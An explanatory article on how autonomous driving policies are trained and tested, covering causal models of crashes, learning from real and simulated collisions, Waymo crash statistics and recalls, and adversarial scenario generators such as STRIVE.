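# Learning Cause and Effect from Simulated Crashes in Autonomous Driving

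## Driving policies, simulators and the language of cause and effect

Autonomous driving is the control of a road vehicle by software instead of a human driver. Engineers train much of that software on examples. Because they cannot let real cars crash for training, many of the examples of danger come from simulators, which are programs that model roads, vehicles and pedestrians. Researchers often steer the simulated traffic into the car. Software trained on thousands of these crashes may have learned what makes a crash happen, or only how to get through the crashes it was trained on. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires vocabulary from machine learning and the statistics of causation.

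### Training a driving policy

A driving policy is the function, usually a neural network, that turns what the car senses into steering, braking and acceleration. The car it controls is called the ego vehicle. In the "end-to-end" designs that now attract most research, one network takes camera images, a navigation command such as "turn left" and the vehicle's state as input, and outputs a trajectory, a short series of points for the car to pass through. A simpler controller converts the trajectory into steering, braking and acceleration commands. The car carries out the first of these commands, and the network plans again.

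Imitation learning trains the policy to copy recorded human driving. The data are pairs: an observation $o_i$ and what the human driver did next, $y_i$. As Yang, Wang and colleagues set out in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), training adjusts the network's parameters θ to minimise the average mismatch

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(y_i, \pi_\theta(o_i)\big),$$

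where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far its output lies from the human's. This is still the dominant method, according to Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, and its weakness is easy to picture. Good drivers rarely drift out of their lane, so recordings hold few examples of getting back into it. A small error puts the car somewhere slightly unlike anything in the data, the next error tends to be larger, and the errors compound. Rowe and colleagues argue that more recordings of the same kind do not cure this. The mismatch is also a crude measure of driving: two trajectories can lie equally far from the human's while one of them brakes hard for no reason.

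Reinforcement learning needs no driver to copy. The policy acts, and at each time step t a reward function written by the designer returns a number $r_t$, for example positive for progress and negative for a collision or for leaving the road. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A crash is useful here because the penalty lowers the value of the actions that led up to it. But training takes many trials, often billions of steps. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, lists autonomous driving among the fields where learning by trial and error in the real world is costly, dangerous or infeasible, so the trials take place in a simulator.

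Many developers combine the two, training a policy by imitation first and then refining it by reward. Another combination is DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), in which the policy drives and an expert program labels each situation it reaches, including those caused by its own mistakes, with what the expert would have done. Rowe and colleagues used a version in which the policy under training drives every vehicle in the scene. Their expert had learned by reinforcement, so no stage of training used human trajectories as targets. The resulting policy scored 38.5 out of 100 on HUGSIM, a photorealistic closed-loop benchmark, about the same as the 38.1 scored by the best human-trained model in their comparison. A policy can evidently reach that level without copying people, although the level is not high.

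### Open loop and closed loop

Researchers test a policy in open loop by feeding it recorded frames and comparing its plans with what the human driver did. The plans don't affect the next frame. In closed-loop simulation, the ego vehicle carries out the plan, the simulator computes the view from the car's new position, and other road users may respond. The benchmark *DriveE2E* (2025) falls between the two. It generates the ego vehicle's view as the car moves but keeps all other traffic on recorded paths, so the traffic is realistic but can't react. If the ego vehicle brakes earlier than the human did, the recorded car behind may hit it, which would not be evidence against the policy.

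How well an open-loop test predicts closed-loop driving depends on what the test measures. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published scores for methods that other researchers had tested both ways. Across seven methods, the distance between planned and human trajectories had a rank correlation of −0.36 with closed-loop driving score, which is indistinguishable from zero in so small a sample. The method with the smallest distance had the second-lowest driving score. NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, checks each four-second plan for collisions, departures from the road and progress. Its score had a correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving across eight methods.

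Eight is a small sample, and a rank correlation shows only that better models tend to score better, not that any of them drives well. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on turns at junctions. On NAVSIM, the plans of four leading models succeeded on 86–95% of turns under a strict rule. In closed loop, under a more lenient rule, the same models passed between 9% and 68%, depending on the model and the simulator. The results differ because NAVSIM tests only positions that a human driver reached, or positions close to them, and the model's mistakes cannot move the car anywhere else. In closed loop, a slight heading error persists. When Gao and colleagues rotated the car by four degrees at the entry to a junction, toward whichever side the model handled worse, the model failed a fifth to a third of the turns that it otherwise passed.

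According to *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), most work on the gap has considered two explanations: drift into unfamiliar situations, and causal confusion, in which a policy relies on a cue that is not the reason for the right action. Studying crashes requires closed-loop simulation, because in a replay the recorded car finishes its drive safely whatever the policy proposes.

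### Two meanings of "adversarial"

In machine learning, an adversarial example is usually an input altered to fool a classifier. The best-known road example comes from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), in which a few black and white stickers made a classifier misread a real stop sign as a sign of the attackers' choosing in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. But *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published attacks on commercial vehicles and found that nearly all had no effect, although the few that worked did so reliably.

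An adversarial scenario leaves the images alone and arranges the traffic. In an example from Ding, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation*, the researcher controls a simulated pedestrian and makes it walk into the path of the car. That pedestrian is an adversary, a road user whose behaviour someone has chosen so that the ego vehicle will fail. Formally, a scenario x consists of a static environment (road shape, signs, lights), the starting conditions of everything that moves, and how each of those things then behaves. A generator with parameters θ draws scenarios from a distribution $p_\theta(x)$, and its designer looks for

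$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta(x)}\big[g(F(x))\big],$$

where F(x) is what the driving system does in scenario x and g scores the danger, for instance by the collision rate. When g rewards crashes or closeness to the ego vehicle, it is a collision objective.

Simulated crashes for training come from adversarial scenarios, and their causes are harder to identify than in the stop sign example, where the stickers clearly caused the error. A search for high values of g finds a collision but doesn't explain it. In *KG-ASG*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) criticize existing generators for often producing crashes with ambiguous causes, such as pile-ups in which it is unclear which vehicle created the conflict. "Cause" therefore needs a more exact definition than it has in conversation.

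### The parked van

*CausalAF* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2021) presents a scenario generator that takes a causal graph as its input. In an example from the paper, a pedestrian steps out from behind a van at the kerb just as the ego vehicle arrives. The van blocks the view between them, so the ego vehicle brakes too late.

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. In Ding and colleagues' graph of this case, an arrow runs from the van to the ego vehicle, since the van affects how the car behaves. Arrows also run to the crash from the ego vehicle and the pedestrian. No arrow runs directly from the van to the crash, because the van contributes to it only by affecting what the car can see. An object that plays no part, such as a bench, has no arrows.

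On real streets, a car that detects a pedestrian brakes, so there should also be an arrow from the pedestrian to the car's braking. Vans and pedestrians are both more common on busy shopping streets, so there should be an arrow from the kind of street to each of them. The kind of street is then a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables vary together even if neither affects the other.

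A structural causal model turns the arrows into equations. Each variable is a function of the variables with arrows into it, plus a noise term u that stands for everything the graph leaves out:

- van := $f_1$(street, $u_1$)
- pedestrian := $f_2$(street, $u_2$)
- braking := $f_3$(van, pedestrian, $u_3$)
- crash := $f_4$(braking, pedestrian, $u_4$)

The noise terms are independent of one another. One might represent the delivery firm's timetable, and another whether a ball rolls into the road.

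In the model, the question of how dangerous a van is can mean two things. P(crash | van) is the probability of a crash given that a van is there. A fleet operator could estimate it from logs by selecting every pass with a van at the kerb and counting the crashes. P(crash | do(van)) is the probability of a crash if someone puts a van there. Setting a variable from outside like this is called an intervention. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines an intervention as a substitution, which here means replacing the equation for the van with "van := present" and leaving the other equations unchanged. This removes every arrow into the van from the graph. To estimate P(crash | do(van)) on the road, the operator would have to park vans on randomly chosen passes, regardless of the street, and count the crashes.

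Some invented figures show how far apart the two can be. Suppose a fifth of the fleet's passes go down busy streets and the rest down quiet ones. A van is in the way on 50% of busy passes and 5% of quiet ones. A pedestrian steps out on 1% of busy passes and 0.1% of quiet ones. When that happens, the car hits the pedestrian 20% of the time if a van blocks the view and 2% of the time if the view is clear. The two probabilities are then

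$$P(\text{crash} \mid \text{van}) = \sum_{s} P(\text{crash} \mid \text{van}, s)\, P(s \mid \text{van}),$$

$$P(\text{crash} \mid \text{do}(\text{van})) = \sum_{s} P(\text{crash} \mid \text{van}, s)\, P(s),$$

with s for the kind of street. Only the last factor differs. Of the passes with a van, 71% are on busy streets, against 20% of all passes. The logs therefore show about 149 crashes per 100,000 passes with a van and 4 per 100,000 without, which makes vans look 36 times as dangerous as an empty kerb. Parking vans at random would give 56 crashes per 100,000, and clearing them all away 5.6. The van's real effect is tenfold, and the rest of the apparent danger belongs to the street.

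Software that learns from recordings can make the same mistake. In Shao's example, an airline ticket seller's records show high prices alongside high sales because both rise during the holidays, and the seller's algorithm infers that higher prices sell more tickets. In imitation learning, the hidden variable may be something the expert knew but the recording omits. If a driver slows beside a van after glimpsing feet under it, and the log doesn't record the feet, the van alone seems to explain the slowing.

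A counterfactual concerns a single case. Suppose a pedestrian stepped out from behind a van and a car hit them. Would the car have hit them if the van had not been there? *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) distinguishes counterfactuals, which describe one unit given what happened to it, from interventions, which describe a population. To answer the question about the van, one infers the values of the noise terms from the evidence, removes the van and runs the equations again with the same noise.

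The invented figures are not enough to determine that answer. If the car would hit with its view blocked every pedestrian it would hit with a clear view, then one in ten of the van crashes would have happened anyway. If the clear-view crashes all come from low sun in the camera, which a van would shade, then none of the van crashes would have happened without the van. Both cases produce the same logs, and the same results when someone parks vans at random. This is an instance of a general theorem in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2021), which uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ranking of causal questions in three levels (observing, intervening, imagining otherwise). The theorem states that data from one level are almost always insufficient to answer the questions above it.

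Simulators are attractive partly because they ease this problem. A user can place the van by hand, or rerun a crash with the same random numbers but without the van. The answer holds for the simulator's equations, and how well it holds for a real street depends on how accurately those equations describe the street.

### Three questions about a driving policy

The van example shows why we should separate three questions that people often conflate: whether the policy avoids crashes, whether it responds to the right features of the scene, and whether it represents the causal graph.

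If every van in a training simulator is white, a policy can avoid crashes there by slowing down for large white shapes at the kerb. Its crash rate may equal that of a policy that slows down because part of the pavement is hidden, so counting crashes in that simulator won't distinguish the two. A tester can distinguish them by repainting the van or replacing it with a tall hedge, because whiteness is a spurious cue, meaning that it predicts the right action in the training data but is not a reason for it. To find out whether a policy responds to the right features, a tester therefore has to intervene on what it senses, changing one thing at a time and observing how it drives.

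A policy that passes such a test may have learned only to slow down when the pavement is hidden, without representing a pedestrian who might be there or the van as the thing hiding them. Unfamiliar combinations would show the difference. If a roadside mirror reveals that the pavement behind the van is empty, the van no longer matters, and a policy with a usable version of the graph could use that information with little or no practice on mirrors. This kind of evidence is harder to get than a crash rate because it has to come from new situations or from inside the network. It also would not guarantee safety. A network could encode the whole graph and still hit the pedestrian if its reward function penalized a late arrival more than a small risk of a collision.

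## Why a self-driving car cannot learn safety by crashing

Reinforcement learning requires crashes to penalise, or a substitute for them. Real crashes have been used this way at least once, to train a machine much smaller than a car.

### A drone that crashed 11,500 times

Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017), in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, taught a hobby drone to fly around cluttered buildings using a single camera. They collected training data by deliberately crashing the drone, because they distrusted the two usual sources. Human pilots avoid obstacles when they can, so recordings of their flights contain no examples of failure. Simulators could reproduce an empty corridor well enough, but they thought the gap between simulation and reality was too wide in a room full of furniture.

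The drone took off, picked a random direction and flew straight until its accelerometer registered a blow. It then used its camera to return to the starting point and picked another direction, repeating this until a collision left it unable to recover. The 11,500 collisions took a little over 40 hours of flying in 20 indoor environments, or about one every 13 seconds. A program labeled the images automatically. It marked the first frames of each flight as places where the drone should fly straight and the last frames before impact as places where it should not, and it discarded the frames in between. A neural network learned to tell the two kinds of frame apart. In use, the network rated the left part of the camera image, the right part and the whole, and the drone turned toward the side with the better rating.

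Gandhi and colleagues compared the crash-trained drone with one steered by a depth-estimating network, and with people who flew using only the drone's camera image. In six indoor settings, four of them absent from the training data, the crash-trained drone flew about two to nine times as far as the depth-based one before hitting something. People flew further than the crash-trained drone in four of the six settings. It flew further than they did in an empty narrow hallway and in the same hallway filled with chairs, where it averaged 87 metres and they averaged 69.

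A car in traffic has none of the advantages the drone had in learning from crashes. Gandhi and colleagues explain that the drone's protective hull was cheap and easy to replace, so even its worst crashes cost almost nothing. It helped just as much that the drone reset itself, the data needed no manual labeling, crashes came every few seconds, and the cause of each one was always clear because the drone had flown straight at something.

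### A takeover in place of a crash

A drone crash destroyed a hull at worst and added a training example, but a car crash can injure or kill people and end the collection of examples altogether. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018. In 2023, a human driver's car struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked and stopped with her underneath, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over to the side of the road (Understanding AI, *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*). According to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the programmes concerned.

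The British company Wayve ran reinforcement learning on a real car without hitting anything. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018), a policy controlled the steering and speed of a small electric car, up to 10 km/h, on a 250-metre stretch of private road with a safety driver on board. The reward was forward speed. When the car left its lane and could not recover, the safety driver took over and the episode ended, so the total reward was highest when the car drove as far as possible between takeovers. After each takeover, the driver returned the car to the middle of the lane, which took about ten seconds.

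Kendall and colleagues had already tuned the method in a simulator and found that ending episodes before things went badly wrong led to a better policy. On the road, the best version learned to drive the whole route without a takeover after 11 episodes and 15 minutes of training. Driving straight ahead at a constant speed, by comparison, led to 11 takeovers on the same route.

A takeover is a less harmful substitute for a crash, but it contains less information. It shows that the safety driver expected trouble, but whether trouble would have followed is a counterfactual question. Developers try to answer it afterwards from the logs, as Kalra and Paddock (2016) describe in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*. The Wayve experiment also left out other traffic. When other drivers wanted to use the road, the team ended the episode with an "undo" command that restored the policy to its earlier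 state, so the car learned nothing from meeting them.

Kendall and colleagues also foresaw that as the policy improved, takeovers would become less frequent and the training signal would weaken. A year later, according to *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), Wayve showed that it could handle complex city streets by imitating human drivers.

### How many miles it takes to see a death

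In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock asked how far a driverless fleet would have to travel without a death to show that its rate was lower.

Let F be the human rate per mile. If the fleet's true rate were also F, the probability of its driving n miles without a death would be $(1-F)^n$, which is very close to $e^{-Fn}$. The fleet has to drive until that probability has fallen to 5%. At that point a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had only a one-in-twenty chance of getting so far, and the statistician can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below F:

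$$e^{-Fn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{F} = \frac{2.996}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years, and this estimate is lenient because it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring a fatality rate of that size to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years.

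When they wrote, Google's whole test fleet was 55 cars, which had driven about 1.3 million miles by themselves in six years. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of that project, had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver by June 2026, according to Waymo's own safety page. That is almost exactly the RAND figure. But the miles were not free of deaths. In September 2025 a Waymo was pulling into a parking lot when a motorcycle hit it from behind. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider died in hospital, as Understanding AI records. Fault doesn't matter here, since the human rate also counts every death whoever caused it. Once a fleet has had one death, the same reasoning requires

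$$e^{-Fn}(1 + Fn) = 0.05,$$

which raises the distance to about 435 million miles. (The national rate is also a rough yardstick for robotaxis that work in a handful of cities, because it includes country roads and freeways.)

Kalra and Paddock wrote about demonstrating that a car is safe, which is a different task from teaching it to be safe, but both tasks depend on the same rare events. Less serious events are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the demonstration would require only about 4 million miles by the formula.

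### About three serious crashes

Waymo's safety page gives a comparison from which anyone can work out how many serious crashes the fleet has had. Over those 271.3 million miles, Waymo estimates, its cars were in 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas. It puts the reduction at 95%, or 94.82% before rounding. If E is the expected number and A the actual one, then

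$$E - A = 55, \qquad A/E = 0.0518,$$

so E is about 58 and A about 3.

The page's figures for individual cities agree. The human rate is 0.10 serious crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. Over Waymo's 92.1 million miles in Phoenix and 82.4 million in San Francisco, those rates and the stated reductions of 89.50% and 93.86% imply one serious crash in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. The reduction is 100% in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, which means Waymo had no serious crashes there.

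The total was also about three in March. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports 45 fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had, which leaves about three. The next 50 million miles or so appear to have added none, but the count may still rise because Waymo lists a case as "unknown" until it has the police report. At one serious crash per 90 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about a trillion miles, a third of what all Americans drive in a year, to have as many serious crashes as the drone had collisions.

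The same arithmetic gives about 180 crashes with an injury of any kind, but most of them show little about how the car drives. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The reviewers found fault mixed or unclear in four. Where Waymo's driving seemed to have contributed, the mistake was nearly always stopping in the wrong place or for too long.

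Waymo has an interest in these figures, so the study by Teoh and colleagues is a valuable outside check. They used the crash reports that operators must file with the federal government. Many of these describe minor scrapes that human drivers would not report, so the researchers read each narrative and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas.

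The study has clear limits. The judgement about reporting is subjective, nearly all the narratives had passages blacked out, and the mileage figures still came from Waymo. The study excluded freeways. Almost half of the Waymos that crashed had nobody in them, so there were fewer people to injure. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but this was based on only two crashes. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", which seems fair.

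Teoh and colleagues judged the Waymo to be the main contributor in five of the 64 crashes, and possibly in another five. Training on these crashes would therefore provide at most ten examples of the car's own mistakes from 50 million miles of driving.

### The curse of rarity

Even when a data set contains some dangerous moments, a network may struggle to learn from them because they are so rare compared with ordinary driving. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) proves a theorem that quantifies this difficulty.

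Training adjusts a network's parameters θ to maximise an average, $\mathbb{E}_P[f_\theta(X)]$, over situations X that occur with distribution P. The function f could be the reward. Each training step needs the gradient μ of that average, which is the direction in which changing θ raises it fastest. Nobody can compute μ exactly, so the training program samples n situations, computes the gradient $Y_i$ for each and takes the mean:

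$$\tilde{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i.$$

Now divide the situations into an ordinary set A and a critical set B, and let p be the probability of a critical one. Liu and Feng define the rarity as $r = -\log_{10} p$, so if one moment in a million is critical, r is 6. They compare $\tilde\mu$ with an estimator that sets every ordinary gradient to zero:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i \, \mathbb{1}_B(X_i),$$

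where $\mathbb{1}_B$ is 1 for critical situations and 0 for the rest.

The theorem rests on two assumptions. One is that ordinary situations contribute nothing to the gradient on average, $\mathbb{E}[Y\,\mathbb{1}_A] = 0$. Each may push the parameters somewhere, but the pushes cancel out. This alone makes both estimators correct on average and $\hat\mu$ at least as precise. The other assumption is that squared gradients are on average as large in critical situations as in the data as a whole, $\mathbb{E}[Y_k^2\,\mathbb{1}_B] = p\,\mathbb{E}[Y_k^2]$ for each component k. The result then follows in a line:

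$$n\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_k) = p\,\mathbb{E}[Y_k^2] - \mu_k^2 \;\le\; p\left(\mathbb{E}[Y_k^2] - \mu_k^2\right) = p\,n\,\mathrm{Var}(\tilde\mu_k),$$

and since $1/p = 10^r$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde\mu_k) \ge 10^r \,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_k).$$

If one moment in a million is critical, keeping the ordinary data makes the variance at least a million times larger. Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential in the rarity, r. Because r is a logarithm, this means the variance ratio is inversely proportional to the probability of a critical event.

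Liu and Feng say they chose the assumptions to simplify the analysis and that they are not strictly necessary in practice. They illustrate the first with an adversary in training, which learns little from traffic that never comes near a collision. A driving policy does learn from ordinary traffic (how to hold a lane, for instance), so for a policy the assumption fits only the part of the objective that concerns crashes. The second assumption is most plausible at the start of training, when the parameters are random. Once a network handles ordinary driving well, its gradients on ordinary data should be small, so that data would do less damage than the theorem implies.

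An invented example shows the theorem's benefit and its limits. Suppose every critical moment has a gradient of +1, every ordinary moment has +1 or −1 at random, and p is one in a million. The true gradient is then 0.000001. With a million sampled moments, the estimate that uses all the data has a typical error of 0.001, a thousand times the true gradient. The critical-only estimate has a typical error of 0.000001, which is a thousand times smaller but still as large as the gradient itself, so the estimate is useless. Reducing the error to a tenth of the gradient takes about 100 critical events. Since a million moments contain one critical event on average, the critical-only estimate needs about 100 million moments, while the estimate that uses all the data needs 100 trillion.

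Discarding ordinary data removes noise but supplies no new crashes. Under the first assumption, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the typical error of $\hat\mu$ relative to the gradient can't fall below about $1/\sqrt{np}$, where $np$ is the expected number of critical events in the sample. This bound is just under 1% for 11,500 independent collisions and 58% for three serious crashes.

The problem gets worse as the car gets safer, because it has fewer crashes to learn from. Human drivers covering Waymo's distance would have had about 58 serious crashes, for which the bound is 13%. Waymo's cars avoided 55 of those, which left about three to learn from. Liu and Feng describe several possible solutions, including training only on critical moments, as their dense reinforcement learning method does, and generating more such moments artificially. They also point out that people typically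 learn to drive in under a hundred hours, which suggests that a learner with enough general knowledge might not need many crashes.

### What a single crash leaves out

Suppose a company wants to learn from a crash involving its fleet. On a rainy morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo not qualified for freeways onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. Over the next two minutes and 18 seconds, four vehicles drove around it safely. Then an SUV trying to get around it collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Understanding AI counts this among the most dramatic crashes Waymo has recently reported.

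Nothing touched the Waymo, so a reward function that penalised only the ego vehicle's collisions would have recorded no failure. A broader function would have had to connect the crash with a decision made more than 138 seconds earlier. If a policy makes ten decisions a second and its discount factor is 0.99, discounting alone shrinks a penalty to about a millionth of its size over that interval. Kendall and colleagues call this difficulty credit allocation. It was much less of a problem for the drone, because the program could attribute each flight's crash to the last few frames.

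In other cases it is unclear whether the car made a mistake. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off. Waymo says that the car braked from 17 to 6 miles an hour, faster than a human driver could have. The speed limit was 25, but a school zone with a limit of 15 began 40 feet away, and a more cautious driver might already have been going slower. It is unclear whether the car would still have hit the child if it had been going 12 miles an hour before it braked. A month earlier, in Palo Alto, a Waymo stopped in a crosswalk to yield to a cyclist, who was crossing against a red light and rode into its side. If the car had kept moving, the cyclist might have passed safely behind it.

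Waymo knows far more about these crashes than outsiders do because it has its sensor recordings of them. But each recording contains only one sequence of events and one outcome, and learning from a crash requires knowing what would have happened if something had been different. Collecting more crash records doesn't fully solve this, because they are a biased sample that omits similar situations that ended safely.

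### What companies do learn from real failures

Engineers do learn from single events, sometimes quickly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water and slowed down, but still drove into it. That same day, Waymo barred its cars from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, and four days later it decided on a recall. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

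A gradient estimate from one example could not have justified changing the whole fleet. People could make that change because they already knew what deep water does to a car. But they used weather rules and maps to change where and when the cars drive. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May, so at that point the software might have responded to a flooded lane as it had before.

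The next recall did change the driving software. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put countermeasures in place. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo concluded that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. By 29 June, all 3,871 affected vehicles had new software meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car down inside them.

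The report describes entries into construction zones, which Waymo could act on without waiting for a collision. Learning from failures in general provides far more examples than learning only from crashes. There were 13 of these entries in under six weeks, compared with about three serious crashes in the fleet's whole history. However, someone has to decide what counts as a failure before anyone can look for it.

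But the fix failed. Eight Waymos entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more did so on 9 November, after Waymo had tightened its limits on the 6th, the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong reported in *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* (2026). None of the 11 cars hit anything. California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). The new recall covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

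Something similar happened with school buses. NHTSA opened an investigation after a news report that a Waymo had failed to stay stopped for a bus with flashing red lights. Waymo updated the software in November 2025. A year later, the regulator was asking whether the update was adequate, since most of the known violations had come after it, The Straits Times reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, so later changes may have worked.

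These recurrences show that a plausible diagnosis and a fleet-wide update can still fail to cover very similar situations. The original fixes may still have helped. The fleet was growing, and nobody outside Waymo knows how many closed lanes and school buses the cars met, so outsiders can't tell whether the failure rate fell.

In one case from the November recalls, a Waymo had stopped correctly in May for a police officer who was directing traffic by hand. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from view, and when the junction looked clear, the car set off without permission and hit another vehicle. Waymo found that the software did not keep following an officer's signal once the officer was out of sight. The company finished updating the fleet on 6 November. This single crash was enough to identify the mechanism, but it could not show whether the new software would also cope with an officer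 who walks to the other side of the junction, or with two officers who give different signals. Engineers have to create those situations themselves to test the software before they happen on a street.

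## How simulators are made to produce crashes

An engineer can script a dangerous situation by hand, for example by putting a car in the next lane and setting the moment when it swerves. Scripting is too slow when a developer needs thousands of situations, so researchers have turned the task of creating them into an optimisation problem. A program repeatedly adjusts the behaviour of the other road users until the ego vehicle crashes.

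### Danger against plausibility

A search that looks only for a high danger score g(F(x)) has an easy and useless solution. A simulated lorry that drives through the central barrier at 150 km/h will hit almost any car. Designers therefore subtract a penalty r(x) for motion that real road users would hardly ever produce:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[\, g(F(x)) - \lambda\, r(x) \,\big].$$

The number λ is the plausibility weight. A common choice for r(x) is −log p(x), where p is a traffic prior, a model of normal road-user movement learned from recorded driving. With this choice, if λ is 1 and g is the log probability of a crash in scenario x, the search finds the most likely scenario given that a crash occurs. A smaller λ lets the search choose more dangerous but less likely scenarios.

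In an invented example, a car cuts in front of the ego vehicle, and the program can change only the gap d between them at that moment. In the recordings the gap averages 20 metres with a standard deviation of 5, so for a normal distribution r(d) = (d − 20)²/50, leaving out a constant. The gap shrinks by 8 metres before the ego vehicle's brakes take effect, so the closest distance between the cars is d − 8 metres, or 0 if d is 8 or less and they collide. The danger score is minus the closest distance, so the highest possible score is 0.

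Take λ = 1. The program starts from a recorded scene with a gap of 20 metres and simulates it. The cars come within 12 metres, so the total is −12. It then tries 19 metres. The closest distance falls to 11, the penalty is 0.02 and the total rises to −11.02, so the program keeps the change. Eleven more rounds bring the gap down to 8 metres, where the cars touch and the total is −2.88. At 7 metres the crash is no worse but the penalty is larger, so the program goes back to 8 and stops. Other weights lead elsewhere:

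| λ | Gap found | Closest distance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | anything up to 8 m | 0 m | Crash, however implausible the cut-in |
| 1 | 8 m | 0 m | Crash; about 1 recorded cut-in in 120 is this tight |
| 5 | 15 m | 7 m | No crash |

The search stops finding crashes when the weight λ exceeds about 2.1, although the policy would crash in roughly one cut-in out of 120. A failed search is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the designer also tries lower weights.

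### Searching inside a traffic model

A real scene has many vehicles, and a generator has to choose a whole path for each one. Changing their positions directly tends to produce unrealistic traffic. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2022) presents STRIVE, a generator that instead searches over compressed descriptions of the paths.

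The traffic prior is a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to turn a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, into realistic data like its training examples. It takes two seconds of a recorded scene, the map and one latent vector per vehicle, and outputs the six seconds of traffic that follow. Likely latent vectors produce ordinary driving. Unlikely ones produce odd driving, but a simple model of steering still keeps each vehicle from sliding sideways or jumping.

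The generator needs a recorded scene and a planner to attack, the part of the driving software that predicts traffic and chooses a path. In each round it decodes the latent vectors into traffic, runs the planner in that traffic, measures the distances and adjusts the vectors. The adjustment requires a gradient, which the generator can't compute through a planner whose code is unavailable. Rempe and colleagues therefore put a stand-in for the planner inside the traffic model, keep refitting it to the path the planner actually takes, and compute gradients through it. A comparison method without the stand-in had to estimate gradients by trial and was about 40 times slower.

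Nobody picks the adversary in advance. The search minimises

$$\sum_i \sum_t \delta_{it}\, \lVert y_{it} - \hat{y}_t \rVert^2, \qquad \delta_{it} \propto e^{-\lVert y_{it} - \hat{y}_t \rVert},$$

where $y_{it}$ is the position of vehicle i at time t and $\hat{y}_t$ is the stand-in's position. The weights δ add up to 1 and are largest for whichever vehicle comes closest. A vehicle 2 metres away has 55 times the weight of one 6 metres away, so the search soon concentrates on a single attacker.

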